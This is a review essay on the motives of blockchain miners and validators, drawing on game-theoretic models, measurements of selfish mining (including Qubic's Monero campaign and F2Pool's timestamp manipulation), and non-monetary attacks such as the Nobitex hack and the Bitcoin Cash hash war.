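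Zhang and Tian (2022), in *On Blockchain We Cooperate*, study validators who do not plan ahead at all. In each round, a validator either follows the protocol or tries to get invalid blocks approved, and chooses by looking at how well each strategy has paid. If a share *x* of validators was honest in the last round, and the two strategies earned *H* and *A*, the honest share in the next round is

*xH*/(*xH* + (1 − *x*)*A*).

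For example, if 60 percent are honest and earn 5 each while the attackers earn 3 each, the honest share rises to 3/4.2, or about 71 percent. Zhang and Tian find three stable results: everyone is honest, everyone attacks, or the two groups coexist in fixed proportions. Which one occurs depends on the network's initial state.

In the model's Ethereum case, a block needs the votes of two thirds of the validators. If at least two thirds are honest at the start, valid blocks are approved and honest validators collect rewards. The attackers can't get anything approved and earn nothing, so nobody copies them and everyone ends up honest. If no more than a third are honest, the attackers win in the same way. If the honest share is between one third and two thirds, neither group can approve a block and the chain stops making progress.

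They generally advise raising rewards relative to punishments, because this can reduce the honest share the network needs at the start. But in their formula, this has an effect only when approval takes less than half of the votes, so that both groups could be large enough to approve blocks. Under a two-thirds rule, the required starting share is two thirds whatever the rewards are.

Zhang and Tian call the attacking strategy Byzantine, but their attackers become honest as soon as honesty pays better. A real Byzantine participant might keep attacking. A government that wanted Ethereum to fail, for example, would have no reason to copy honest validators just because they earned more. The model therefore shows how honesty could spread among people who want money and have limited foresight, but it doesn't show that the network could withstand a large group with another goal.

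### Caring about the network and feeling ashamed

Other models include non-monetary goals directly in the utility function. *Towards a Formal Framework of the Ethereum Staking Market* (2025) describes a model by Ma (2024) in which people choose how to stake their ether partly for the return and partly for convenience, trust or commitment to decentralisation. The model predicts that changing the amount of new ether paid to stakers would not alter anyone's preferred method. This prediction depends on a simple assumption about costs, and the model leaves out competition between stakers for the available rewards.

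*Blockchain Participation Games* (Chaidos, Kiayias and Markakis, 2023) includes the value that a person places on the blockchain continuing to work. Suppose a working chain is worth 1,000 to someone who has a 2 percent chance of being selected for a task in each period. Taking part costs 1 a period, and the task pays 40. If the chain would certainly keep working without this person, the 1,000 makes no difference to the decision. Taking part is then worth 2 percent of 40, or 0.8, and the person stays out. If completing the task would raise the chain's chance of working from 95 to 97 percent, taking part is worth about 1.18, and the person joins.

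Supporters who care only about the result can therefore be as tempted to free-ride as people who care only about money. Newman's small miners were cheap to bribe for the same reason. Pride and shame differ because they depend on what a person does, even if that doesn't affect the result.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Delegation Incentives in Blockchain Governance* (Kovalchuk, Rodinko and Oliynykov, 2022) includes these feelings in a model of voting on Cardano, another proof-of-stake cryptocurrency. Cardano has a fund that pays for projects its users choose. Users can hand their votes to delegates, who earn rewards for the work, and someone seeking money for a project might try to bribe the delegates.

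Let *C* be the bribe, *R* the delegate's rewards over a series of voting rounds, *E* the cost of the effort that honest voting takes, and *d* the chance that somebody detects the bribe, which would cost the delegate *R*. An "emotional" delegate feels shame worth *K* after accepting and pride worth *K* after refusing. Accepting is worth *C* + (1 − *d*)*R* − *K*, and refusing is worth *R* − *E* + *K*. The delegate therefore accepts only if

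*C* > *dR* − *E* + 2*K*.

The moral price appears twice because a corrupt delegate feels shame and also misses out on the pride. The briber feels shame too, so the project has to bring in an extra 3*K* before bribery is worthwhile.

In the paper's main example, the briber would gain $1 million, the delegates share $360,000 in each of eight rounds, and the chance of detection is 96 percent. Bribery can then be profitable only if the briber needs less than 37.4 percent of the voting stake to win. But Kovalchuk and colleagues set the moral price to zero in all their numerical results, including this one, so the 37.4 percent figure applies to delegates who feel neither shame nor pride and stay honest for fear of losing future income.

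That protection depends heavily on detection, which the paper assumes is almost certain. If the chance of detection were 70 percent, under the same formula a briber could profitably buy up to 51 percent of the stake. A moral price of about $2,300 for each 1 percent of the stake that a delegate controls would return the limit to 37.4 percent. That is small next to the roughly $27,000 in rewards that a delegate with 1 percent could earn over the eight rounds, so conscience could plausibly make up for weaker detection. But a fixed *K* may be the wrong way to represent conscience. The nursery parents felt less obliged to be on time once lateness had a price, and a delegate might feel less ashamed of taking a bribe if bribes became normal.

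## Measurements and surveys of working networks

Blockchains are public, so researchers can check whether miners and validators take the profits that are available according to the models. In the best-known case, selfish mining, they mostly seem not to, although instructions have been public since 2013. However, they have eagerly taken other profits.

### How selfish mining pays

*Majority is not Enough* (Eyal and Sirer, 2013) showed that a miner can earn more than a fair share of Bitcoin's rewards without having most of the mining power. A selfish miner who finds a block keeps it secret and starts work on the next one. If the miner finds that one too before anyone else finds a block, the secret branch is two blocks ahead. Everyone else keeps working on the public branch, and when that branch is only one block behind, the selfish miner publishes the secret one. The secret branch is longer,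 so the network adopts it and the others' recent blocks earn nothing.

The risky moment comes when the miner holds only one secret block and somebody else finds a rival. The selfish miner then publishes at once and the two blocks compete. Let *γ* be the share of the other miners' power that builds on the selfish miner's block. Selfish mining beats honest mining if the miner's share of all mining power is between one half and

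(1 − *γ*)/(3 − 2*γ*).

If no other miners build on the selfish miner's block, *γ* is 0 and the threshold is 1/3. If half of the other miners do, *γ* is 1/2 and the threshold is 1/4. By Eyal and Sirer's revenue formula, a selfish miner with 30 percent of the mining power would end up with 27.3 percent of the accepted blocks in the first case and 32.7 percent in the second.

Eyal and Sirer thought the real threshold in 2013 was close to zero, because a pool could place extra computers around the network to spread its own block first. They proposed that miners choose at random between branches of equal length, which would set *γ* at one half. They also expected profit-seekers to keep joining a selfish pool until it had a majority, because its members earn more as it grows. Some miners might refuse to join out of fairness or concern for the network, but Eyal and Sirer guessed that there were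 too few of them to keep a selfish pool below a third of the mining power. Some pools already held more than a quarter of the power, and at times more than a third, but no selfish pool has taken over Bitcoin since 2013.

One reason may be that the gain comes late. Selfish mining wastes blocks, which slows the chain, and the selfish miner also loses income until the software lowers the difficulty of finding blocks. *Where does the 33.33% threshold for selfish mining come from?*, a post on a Bitcoin developers' forum, describes a simulated selfish miner with 40 percent of the mining power who got 46.9 percent of the accepted blocks over 100 days. But the simulation never adjusted the difficulty, so the network produced only 9,806 blocks instead of the usual 14,400. The selfish miner earned 4,595 of them, about 20 percent fewer than the 5,760 it would have earned by mining honestly.

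Bitcoin adjusts its mining difficulty every 2,016 blocks. At the simulated rates, the selfish miner would be about 240 blocks behind at the first adjustment and would break even a little over six weeks after starting. Researchers call this delay the profit lag (*Bitcoin under Volatile Block Rewards*, 2024). *Examining Attacks on Consensus and Incentive Systems in Proof-of-Work Blockchains* (2024), a literature review, rejects some critics' argument that selfish mining is unprofitable because the attack must last so long. A six-week delay matters little to a company that expects to mine for years, but more to a miner who fears that people will notice the attack and the price will fall.

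### Searching old blocks for selfish miners

Li, Campajola and Tessone (2024), in *Statistical detection of selfish mining in proof-of-work blockchain systems*, searched the records of Bitcoin, Litecoin, Ethereum, Bitcoin Cash and Monacoin, a small Japanese currency, from each coin's launch to the end of 2020. They counted how often each miner had two blocks in a row, because a selfish miner's accepted blocks tend to come in bunches. An honest miner with 30 percent of the network's computing power should have two in a row about 450 times in 5,000 blocks (0.3 × 0.3 × 5,000). More than 491 times would be suspicious at the usual 5 percent significance level, but they applied a stricter standard because they were testing many miners at once.

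Li and colleagues found many suspicious miners in Monacoin and Bitcoin Cash and fewer in Ethereum. A second test, for miners who might be sharing secret blocks with each other, picked out two pairs in Bitcoin and one in Litecoin. Monacoin stood out because, even after the researchers grouped addresses that seemed to share an owner, more than 46 percent of its miners failed the first test in every period in which they were active. A selfish mining attack on Monacoin that cost about $90,000 was reported in May 2018, and the number of suspicious miners peaked that June and July.

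The test detects bunching but not its cause. Slow networks can also produce bunching, though Li and colleagues simulated ordinary delays and found that these would make only a few miners look suspicious. In *Undetectable Selfish Mining*, Bahrani and Weinberg (2023) discussed an earlier version of this work and pointed out that honest miners who favour their own blocks in a tie would also fail such a test.

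A more serious problem is that the test assumes each miner's power stays constant within a period. Suppose an honest miner has 20 percent of the power for the first 2,500 blocks and 40 percent for the next 2,500. The limit for its average of 30 percent is 491 pairs, but the miner should find about 500 (100 in the first half and 400 in the second). Li and colleagues acknowledge that miners may vary their power. On a small coin that miners join for a few days and then leave, such changes could account for many of the failures.

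The Monacoin result is also hard to explain by the profit motive. No more than two miners at a time can each hold over a third of the mining power, so most of the suspicious miners must have been too small to gain from selfish mining unless their blocks spread unusually fast. Either many miners were losing money by selfish mining, perhaps because of bounded rationality or a taste for risk, as Li and colleagues suggest, or the test was often detecting something else. The test can also miss selfish miners who collect rewards at many unconnected addresses.

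### Qubic's campaign on Monero

Researchers had much better evidence in 2025, when a selfish miner publicly identified itself. Monero is a cryptocurrency designed to hide who pays whom. Qubic is a separate blockchain network with its own token, QUBIC, and it directs its miners' computing power to outside tasks. That August, Qubic used that power to mine Monero and advertised the result as a "51% takeover" and a demonstration of selfish mining. It reported selling the Monero it earned and using the proceeds to buy and destroy QUBIC tokens and to pay its miners bonuses.

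*Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (Lee and Kim, 2025) reconstructs the campaign from several sources, because Monero's blocks don't reveal who receives the reward. Lee and Kim ran their own Monero node from 29 September to 17 October and used public nodes for earlier blocks. From 26 September they also checked every five seconds which block Qubic's pool was telling its miners to build on. Two Monero users, Sergei Chernykh and DataHoarder, gave them blocks collected from Qubic's internal traffic. Qubic also published its view keys after each week ended, which let anyone confirm which rewards it had received.

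Qubic's blocks had a recognisable pattern in a field that miners fill in themselves. Lee and Kim used this pattern to identify 13,000 blocks, of which 12,989 were also in the volunteers' records. Those records contained another 782 blocks that the search had missed. The combined count was 13,782 of 58,944 blocks, or 23.38 percent.

That percentage is Lee and Kim's estimate of Qubic's average share of Monero's mining power. The share approached or briefly passed 50 percent in a few hourly measurements, but it never reached 51 percent over a whole day or week, so Qubic had no lasting majority. Qubic still disrupted the network. Many more blocks than usual were discarded in favour of rival blocks, and the discarded branches were longer than usual.

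Lee and Kim identified ten periods of sustained disruption, when Qubic was probably mining selfishly. Qubic averaged 28.33 percent of the mining power in these periods but got only 25.75 percent of the accepted blocks. Eyal and Sirer's model explains most of this shortfall. In a tie, almost nobody else built on Qubic's block, so *γ* was close to zero and the threshold for profitable selfish mining was a third of the mining power. The model predicts that a selfish miner of Qubic's size would get 24.56 percent of the blocks, so Qubic got slightly more than predicted but less than it would have by mining honestly. Qubic had more than a third of the mining power in five of the ten periods, and in two of those its share of accepted blocks was clearly higher than its share of mining power.

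Selfish mining can also pay off afterwards. Monero updates its difficulty continually, so a miner who has slowed the chain can go back to honest mining while blocks are still easy to find. Lee and Kim recalculated what the difficulty would have been without the slowdown and estimated that this earned Qubic about 462 extra blocks in the gaps between disruptions. It wasn't enough to make up the loss:

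| | Blocks Qubic earned | Blocks expected from honest mining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten disrupted periods | 3,239 | 3,649.7 | −410.7 |
| Gaps after them | 7,806 | 7,855.3 | −49.3 |
| Total | 11,045 | 11,505.0 | −460.0 |

Overall, Qubic earned 4 percent less than it would have by mining honestly. Lee and Kim tried 80 definitions of the disrupted periods, and under every definition, Qubic's yield in those periods was lower than the yield from honest mining.

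### What Qubic may have wanted

Some of the loss was due to mistakes. At least eleven times, Qubic produced two blocks with the same parent, so it was competing with itself. Six of these cases came within about 95 minutes in August, during a period when Qubic also lost all 14 of its ties with other miners. Lee and Kim suspect that Qubic's system for handing out work had failed.

Other departures from the textbook strategy may have been sensible. Later in the campaign, Qubic often published its secret blocks while it still had a two-block lead, which avoids ties but gives up some of the possible gain. By then it had reason to be careful, because Monero users were reading its internal messages, reconstructing its secret blocks and trying to publish them first. Qubic encrypted the messages, changed the encryption several times, and eventually left the transactions out of the blocks it shared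 internally so that nobody could rebuild them in time.

Zawy, a contributor to the same Bitcoin forum, called the campaign "a costly advertising gimmick" in *Qubic attack on Monero*, but the advertising was fairly cheap. Monero pays 0.6 coins per block, so the 460 missing blocks were worth 276 coins, or about $81,000 at the price on 17 October. This excludes the bonuses Qubic paid to attract miners. Several news outlets repeated Qubic's claim of a takeover, and a small project might well consider $81,000 a fair price for that attention.

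If the aim was to raise the value of QUBIC, it failed over the period from 1 August to 17 October. Lee and Kim report that the token lost 43.2 percent, although their figures imply that it peaked about 26 percent above its starting price, so anyone who sold then could have made money. Any attempt to sabotage Monero also failed by this measure, because Monero's price ended the period only 1.0 percent lower. Prices can't establish what Qubic's leaders wanted, and many other things move the price of a small token.

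The people who supplied the machines may have had simpler motives than the people who ran the campaign. A miner who joined for the bonuses could have wanted only profit and had no opinion about Monero.

The poor returns from mining do not prove that Qubic wanted something other than money. A company that spends $81,000 on advertising usually hopes to earn it back, so publicity would be a financial payoff from outside mining. Qubic may also have wrongly expected selfish mining itself to be profitable. Or its engineers may have wanted to show that the attack works for its own sake, which would be a goal other than money. The block data alone cannot separate these explanations, but internal plans from before August, or records of who traded QUBIC and when, would help.

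### Shaved timestamps on Ethereum

A large mining pool made a less noticeable profit from Ethereum for two years. Before Ethereum switched to proof of stake, its software set the difficulty of each block partly from the time since the previous one, using timestamps that miners wrote themselves. A block stamped less than nine seconds after the previous one was harder to mine and counted as more work, and the credit fell in steps of nine seconds after that.

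Yaish, Stern and Zohar, in *Uncle Maker*, describe how a miner can displace an honest block by falsifying a timestamp. Suppose the latest block has a timestamp 12 seconds after its parent's. An attacker can mine a rival block on the same parent and give it a false timestamp only 8 seconds after the parent's. The shorter gap makes the rival count as more work, so the network adopts it and drops the honest block. They prove that the attacker is as likely to succeed as to find a block honestly, so the attempt carries no extra risk.

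F2Pool, then Ethereum's second-largest pool, mined no blocks with a timestamp gap that was a multiple of nine seconds. If gaps varied randomly around Ethereum's average of about 14 seconds, roughly one block in twelve should have had such a gap. The obvious explanation is that F2Pool moved the timestamps of these blocks back so that their gaps fell in the next lower nine-second band. One of its co-founders later acknowledged the manipulation.

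This is what the profit-seeking model predicts, and it makes a general culture of honesty a less convincing explanation for the lack of selfish mining. But the model also predicts that every other miner would do the same, and Yaish and colleagues single out only one, which used a more aggressive version. Pools that didn't use the trick passed up extra profit for two years, perhaps because they hadn't noticed it or thought the gain was too small to matter.

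### Selling the right to build blocks

Ethereum's validators now make far more from a practice that the rules allow, accepting bids to propose blocks that others have assembled. The order of transactions in a block can be worth a lot of money. For example, someone who sees a large purchase waiting can buy first, let the purchase push up the price, and sell immediately afterwards. Specialists called builders look for such opportunities, assemble complete blocks, and bid to have a validator propose them. Most of this bidding goes through a program called MEV-Boost. A validator who could earn 0.03 ETH by assembling a block alone might get a bid of 0.08 ETH from a builder who expects to make 0.10 ETH.

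About 91 percent of block proposers accept such offers and sign blocks without checking what is in them. Greenfield Capital, an investment firm, estimates that validators have received $1.36 billion in fees and payments from block production since the start of 2024, while builders kept $400 million. The $1.36 billion includes ordinary tips from users, so it overstates what validators earned from ordering transactions. Builders have been keeping more lately, with a surplus above 35 percent of what validators received in many weeks of 2026, compared with 29.4 percent over the whole period.

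Validators had to install extra software to get this money, but one convenient program was enough to overcome the laziness about changing defaults that Buterin described. The figures are weaker evidence of whether validators would cheat, because selling a block breaks no rule, risks no deposit and doesn't frighten investors. They show only that nearly all validators take easy money.

### Leaving out sanctioned transactions

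The same market has made it possible to measure a legal motive. The United States Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes a list of people and addresses that Americans may not deal with. Some relays that pass blocks to validators refuse blocks that contain transactions from those addresses.

According to The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%*, relays that filter transactions to comply with US sanctions supplied 80 percent of Ethereum's daily blocks in November 2022. The share later fell to 27 percent, as more than 60 percent of validators began using relays that don't filter, such as Ultra Sound Money and Agnostic. These figures are old and don't show how common filtering is in 2026. In March 2025, the Treasury also lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of coins and had been the best-known Ethereum target.

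Even 80 percent compliance mostly delayed sanctioned transactions rather than blocking them. If each block has a 20 percent chance of accepting a sanctioned transaction, the transaction waits five blocks on average, or about a minute. At 27 percent compliance, the average wait is about 16 seconds. Nearly every validator would have to refuse a transaction to block it completely.

A company that turns down a small fee to avoid a large fine is still maximising its income, so compliance is mostly an outside gain or loss of the kind Huitema imagined for miners. But the figures can't show how many validators meant to comply. A validator who connected to a filtering relay may have chosen it because it had the best bids. Validators who left filtering relays may have objected to censorship, found better offers elsewhere or decided that prosecution was unlikely.

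### Loyalty, inertia and what people say

The remaining roughly 9 percent of Ethereum's proposers assemble their own blocks, which usually earns them less. Some probably do it on principle, because they don't want a few builders to control what gets into the chain. Others may never have got round to installing MEV-Boost.

The motives of Monero's miners are similarly unclear. Qubic paid bonuses to miners who joined its pool, but on average more than three quarters of Monero's blocks still came from miners outside it. Those miners may have been loyal to Monero, but they may also have stayed out of habit or because they doubted Qubic, whose token lost nearly half its value in eleven weeks. Staying took no effort, so it is weak evidence of loyalty.

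The volunteers who spied on Qubic are more convincing evidence of non-monetary motives. They set up monitoring computers across the network, broke Qubic's first encryption scheme and rebuilt its secret blocks, and no protocol paid them. They may have owned Monero and wanted to protect its price, but protecting one's own coins is a weak reason to do work that benefits every owner. Attachment to the project or enjoyment of the fight seems a more likely motive. Lee and Kim could not tell whether the volunteers' efforts reduced Qubic's income.

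Researchers can survey people about why they mine, stake, run nodes or hold coins, but a survey usually counts each person equally, whereas a network's security depends on computing power or stake. Suppose 95 hobbyists say they mine to support the network and five companies say they mine for profit. The sample is 95 percent idealists even if the five companies own nearly all the machines. Enthusiasts are also more likely to fill in a questionnaire, belief in the technology is a more flattering answer than money, and nobody planning an attack will mention it. So even a large survey of miners could not supply the upper limit on hostile participants that Reynouard and colleagues' models require, although it might show how many ordinary participants have reasons besides money for taking part.

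### Why selfish mining is rare

Large-scale selfish mining is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, at least on Bitcoin. A participant in the forum discussion of the one-third threshold counted 22 stale blocks (valid blocks that lost to a rival) among 39,240, or about one in 1,800. By comparison, about a third of all blocks became stale in the simulation with a 40 percent selfish miner.

Bahrani and Weinberg designed a version of selfish mining that is harder to detect. It spreads out the stale blocks so that they look like the effect of a slow network, and it is profitable with 38.2 percent of the mining power. But observers also know roughly how slow the network is. By the forum participant's formula, Bitcoin's stale blocks imply a typical delay of about half a second, while a stale rate of 10 percent would imply about a minute. A cautious selfish miner could keep the extra stale blocks rare,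 but the profits would then be tiny. Based on delay figures that came partly from a chatbot, the same participant suspects that large pools may be holding blocks back for about a fifth of a second.

Size is a better explanation. *Partial Selfish Mining for More Profits* (2022) reports that Bitcoin's largest pool had 16 percent of the mining power, about half of what a poorly connected selfish miner needs. Smaller miners could combine, but they would have trouble trusting each other to share the gains. By 2026 four pools held about 70 percent, so two of them together might have enough. The theory predicts losses like Qubic's for a miner who usually has less than a third.

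Miners may also fear that selfish mining would reduce the value of their coins and machines. Bahrani and Weinberg argue that if people detected a selfish miner, the price could fall enough to outweigh the miner's gain, and that a short position would not remove the uncertainty about how the market would react. Monero gives this fear little support, because its price ended almost where it began after weeks of publicity about a takeover. But the fear can deter miners even if it is mistaken, and Monero's miners had less to lose than miners with specialised machines, because they use ordinary processors that they can put to other work. Zawy concludes from the campaign, as Budish did from theory, that specialised machines make a network safer.

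Norms against cheating may hold some miners back, but F2Pool's record suggests that they are weak when cheating is profitable and carries little risk. The timestamp trick did not require a third of the network's power or weeks of lost income, and nobody noticed it for two years. Selfish mining on Bitcoin lacks these advantages. It also requires a pool to write and run software that few people have tested on a live network. When Qubic tried selfish mining, it competed with itself for part of August.

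## Case reports of attacks not made for money

In June 2025, hackers took more than $90 million in bitcoin, ether, dogecoin and other coins from Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and sent the coins to addresses from which nobody can spend them. Israel and Iran had been firing missiles at each other for several days. *Pro-Israel group hacks Iranian crypto exchange for $90 million* (Weiss, 2025) reports that a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow claimed responsibility and accused Nobitex of helping the Iranian government finance terrorism and evade sanctions.

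### Ninety million dollars thrown away

A cryptocurrency address is normally derived from a secret key, which is needed to spend the coins sent there. People who want a few chosen letters in an address generate random keys until one produces them. The Nobitex hackers used addresses containing insults to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, one of them 18 characters long. If each character has 58 possible values, a computer making a trillion tries a second would need more than a trillion years to find a matching key. The hackers almost certainly made up the addresses and had no keys to spend the coins. The networks still accepted the transfers because their software checks only that an address has a valid format.

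The hackers' identity is less certain than their motive. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the analytics firm Elliptic could not itself link the transfers to Predatory Sparrow. But anyone can verify on the public blockchains that whoever made the transfers gave up the money. SecurityWeek's *Predatory Sparrow Burns $90 Million on Iranian Crypto Exchange* quotes another firm, Chainalysis, which called the hack the first of this scale "exclusively for geopolitical purposes". Predatory Sparrow had claimed an attack on an Iranian bank the day before, and researchers had linked the group to attacks on petrol stations and a steel company.

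Thieves rarely get full value for stolen coins, so the hackers gave up less than $90 million. If they could have cashed in half, they gave up $45 million. Nobitex would have lost just as much if the hackers had kept the coins, so they must have valued the political message more than the money they gave up. Giving up stolen coins is weaker evidence that they would spend $45 million of their own money. Even $90 million is less than 1 percent of the $10.3 billion it would cost to buy enough machines for a majority attack on Bitcoin.

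Behnke (2025), in *Explained*, reports that the hackers took the coins from Nobitex's hot wallets, which are connected to the internet, probably after obtaining private keys. Miners and validators processed the transfers as the rules require, so the attack did not interfere with any consensus protocol. According to OODA Loop, Nobitex said its offline wallets were safe and promised to cover the losses from its insurance fund and its own resources.

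### CoiledCoin and nearly free sabotage

In January 2012, a Bitcoin developer known as Luke-Jr, who ran the mining pool Eligius, directly attacked the chain of a new currency called CoiledCoin. On Bitcoin Wiki's *Talk:Eligius* (2012), another editor described a majority attack that stopped the network from confirming transactions. Luke-Jr admitted responsibility but said that the attack was personal and "did not involve the miners of Eligius". The evidence that the attack ended the currency is poor, as it comes from a short user-written note, 1Cademy's *2012 attack on CoiledCoin cryptocurrency*.

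CoiledCoin was vulnerable because it allowed merged mining, in which miners use the same computations to compete for blocks on two chains. A Bitcoin miner can mine a second coin this way without buying machines or earning fewer bitcoins, but few do when the coin is new. If miners with 2 percent of Bitcoin's mining power are mining a new coin, a pool with another 3 percent can join and immediately hold 60 percent of the coin's mining power.

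Luke-Jr's motive has to be inferred from later remarks. In *Looking for GREAT C++ developer for exciting opportunity in bitcoin space*, Duffield (2013) advertised on a developers' mailing list for help with a merge-mined coin, and the developer Peter Todd warned that such coins were easy to attack. Luke-Jr disagreed, arguing that only "scam" coins, whose promoters wanted to push up the price and sell, were at real risk, because an attacker would do better by investing in a sound coin than by attacking it. He didn't mention CoiledCoin, but the remark suggests he attacked it because he disapproved of it.

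Another developer, Jorge Timón, defended merged mining with an example in which one coin pays miners 10 a day and the other coins mined with it pay 90. An outsider who matches all the existing miners must spend 100 a day, but recovers between 45 and 90 by mining the other coins honestly, so the attack costs between 10 and 55 a day. A coin that paid the same 10 but was mined alone would cost only 10 a day to attack. Todd accepted the argument if miners were rational and had equal opportunities, but doubted that they were, especially on small coins. An existing Bitcoin pool also avoids most of these costs, because it would be running its machines anyway.

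The same thread contains an early version of Hallam-Baker's objection. David Vorick argued that anyone able to attack a large coin would have too much invested in cryptocurrency to risk it. Timón replied that one shouldn't assume this of an attacker. Although heavily involved in cryptocurrency, Timón would have been "very happy" to see Dogecoin disappear and would have considered attacking it, given enough equipment.

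Luke-Jr probably gave up very little, at most the rewards he would have earned by mining CoiledCoin honestly. Dislike was enough to motivate an attack this cheap, but we can infer little from it about attacks that cost billions. Andresen (2012), then Bitcoin's lead developer, called the attack "mean" but said a system that needs everybody to play nice is broken.

### The Bitcoin Cash factions

Bitcoin Cash, which had separated from Bitcoin in 2017, split in two on 15 November 2018 after its supporters disagreed about a software update. The mining company Bitmain and the investor Roger Ver backed a version called ABC. Calvin Ayre, a billionaire, and Craig Wright, who claimed to be Satoshi Nakamoto, backed one called SV. Each side mined heavily to make its chain the longer one, until SV's side gave up on 24 November.

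*Bitcoin vs. Bitcoin Cash* (2019) explains why this lost money. Bitcoin and Bitcoin Cash use the same mining machines, so profit-seeking miners move between them until both pay equally well. If a Bitcoin Cash coin is worth 5 percent as much as a bitcoin, they pay equally when Bitcoin Cash has 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8 percent, of the combined mining power. A faction that pushes Bitcoin Cash's share to 10 percent earns 45 percent of what its machines would earn from Bitcoin.

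Most miners left, as the profit model predicts. At the start of the contest, only five miners, all on ABC's side, were producing ABC's blocks. One of them at times had about 60 percent of ABC's mining power. Other miners came back when the contest ended.

The reported losses depend on what the factions paid for their computing power. Bloomberg News' *Bitcoin cash clash is costing billions with no end in sight* (2018) cited an estimate of about $700,000 a day from BitMEX Research, the research arm of a cryptocurrency exchange. It added $1 million a day, estimated by the developer Jimmy Song, for the income the machines could have earned from Bitcoin. The two numbers may overlap, because if Song's figure is the difference between what mining each coin paid, it already includes the loss.

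BitMEX Research's running total of miners' losses had reached as much as $6.1 million by 19 November, according to International Business Times' *Bitcoin Cash Hard Fork Dispute Costing Miners Millions In Revenue, Research Finds* (2018). CriptoNoticias reported that two days later the total was $8.9 million, assuming the miners had rented all their computing power. If they had used their own machines and cheap electricity, they would have lost about $3.4 million, $2.2 million of it on SV's side. All these totals come from BitMEX Research, so they do not confirm one another.

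The factions may still have been trying to make money. A fund manager told Bloomberg News that whoever controlled the coin could influence its price. Another analyst stressed prestige and power, and compared the contest to a company takeover. According to CryptoSlate's *BitMEX Research* (2019), Wright and Ayre probably held large amounts of SV's coin, which would lose much of its value if their miners stopped. Someone with a million coins would recover a $2.2 million loss if the mining kept the price $2.20 higher. SV's supporters also presented the fight as a matter of principle. A statement from their side, PR Newswire's *Bitcoin BCH Hash War* (2018), called it a vote by miners and complained that ABC was relying on temporary, rented power.

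This was a fight over the consensus rules, but extra mining power could not settle it as the factions hoped. *Pitchforks in Cryptocurrencies* (Judmayer, Stifter and colleagues, 2018) explains that when two versions have incompatible rules, each can survive as a separate currency, however long the other chain grows. To destroy the other currency, a faction would have to mine empty blocks on it, giving up rewards on its own chain for coins that would become worthless if the attack succeeded.

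Judmayer and colleagues also describe a way to avoid that sacrifice. A new currency could accept empty blocks from the old chain as its own proof of work, so that miners earn new coins for clogging the old chain. An attacker with 34 percent of the old chain's power would produce about a third of its blocks, all empty, and would lose only the transaction fees while still collecting the block rewards. If the new currency became valuable, even a failed attack could be profitable. A political dispute about rules would then give people who want only money a reason to attack.

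### A state that steals and a state that bans

North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in ether from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, according to the FBI. They had tampered with the software Bybit used to approve transfers, so its staff signed a different transaction from the one shown on their screens. As at Nobitex, the chain correctly processed a transfer with valid signatures.

The Bybit thieves tried to keep what they took, quickly exchanging much of the ether for bitcoin and spreading it over many addresses. United Nations investigators have reported that North Korea uses stolen cryptocurrency to fund its weapons programmes. The hackers' aim may be political, but they need money to achieve it, so they fit the profit model well. They would lose money if Ethereum or Bitcoin collapsed before they had sold their coins. Knowing that attackers work for a state is therefore not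 enough to predict whether they want a currency to fail.

China acted against Bitcoin through law. In May 2021 its State Council announced a crackdown on mining, citing financial risk, and provincial governments closed mining farms over the next few weeks. Officials later cited energy use and carbon emissions as well. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of Bitcoin's mining power had already fallen from about three quarters in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021, before the crackdown.

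Bitcoin's total computing power fell by about half between May and early July. Blocks slowed to roughly one every 14 minutes, until the software cut the mining difficulty by 28 percent on 3 July, the largest cut in Bitcoin's history. After the cut, a machine that was still running found about 39 percent more blocks. This drew in more mining elsewhere, while Chinese companies shipped machines to the United States, Kazakhstan and other countries. Cambridge's data showed more than a fifth of all mining back in China by September, apparently in secret. By December the network had regained its earlier computing power.

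The recovery supports the ordinary economic model. Some miners left because the law changed their payoffs, and others replaced them because mining had become more profitable. But the episode did not test whether Bitcoin could survive sabotage. A government trying to destroy the currency might have seized the machines and used them to rewrite the chain, without having to buy any. In early July, roughly as many machines were idle as were running, so an attacker who collected the idle ones could have controlled about half of the total power. China's choice suggests that it wanted to remove mining from its territory more than it wanted to destroy Bitcoin, although its officials may never have considered an attack.

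### When victims attack back

A thief who reverses a payment leaves in place the original branch of the chain, where the victim is still paid. The victim can therefore rent mining power and extend that branch until it is the longest again. *Double-Spend Counterattacks* (Moroz, Aronoff and colleagues, 2020) examines when this threat would prevent the theft.

In the model, the thief and the victim take turns choosing whether to attack or give up. Each attack costs money, and the disputed coins lose value as the fight continues. The victim, typically an exchange, also loses future business if it accepts the theft, while the thief is anonymous and has no reputation to lose. In the invented example below, the coins start at $100,000 and lose $20,000 with each attack, and each attack costs $35,000.

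| Attack | Made by | Coins' value afterwards | Value minus the cost of this attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thief | $80,000 | $45,000 |
| 2 | Exchange | $60,000 | $25,000 |
| 3 | Thief | $40,000 | $5,000 |
| 4 | Exchange | $20,000 | −$15,000 |

If giving up would cost the exchange $25,000 in lost business, it would make the fourth attack, which would lose it only $15,000. The thief would not make a fifth, because that would leave the coins worthless. Knowing this, the thief would not make the third attack either, so the exchange could safely make the second. The thief would then lose $35,000 by making the first attack, so the theft never happens.

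Without the reputation cost, the exchange would not make the fourth attack. The thief could then profit from the third, so the exchange would give up after the first and the thief would keep the coins. Moroz and colleagues prove that the threat works if the reputation cost is greater than the value the coins lose with each attack, which is $20,000 here.

The result holds only if fighting becomes less profitable as it goes on. A falling price would have that effect, but Moroz and colleagues acknowledge that prices do not always fall after an attack. Bitcoin Gold's price fell after the attacks of May 2018 but rose after another in January 2020. Rising costs could have the same effect. Moroz and colleagues also point out that a thief who robs several exchanges at once has more at stake than any single victim, which could shift the advantage to the thief.

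In February 2020, a monitoring system called the Reorg Tracker recorded eight replacements of recent blocks on Bitcoin Gold over about four days, with about $120,000 at stake in total. The replacements seem to form three sequences. Two were an attack followed by a counterattack, and in the third this happened twice. If Moroz and colleagues have identified the sequences correctly, the defender made the last replacement in each. They call the evidence preliminary, and nobody has identified the participants.

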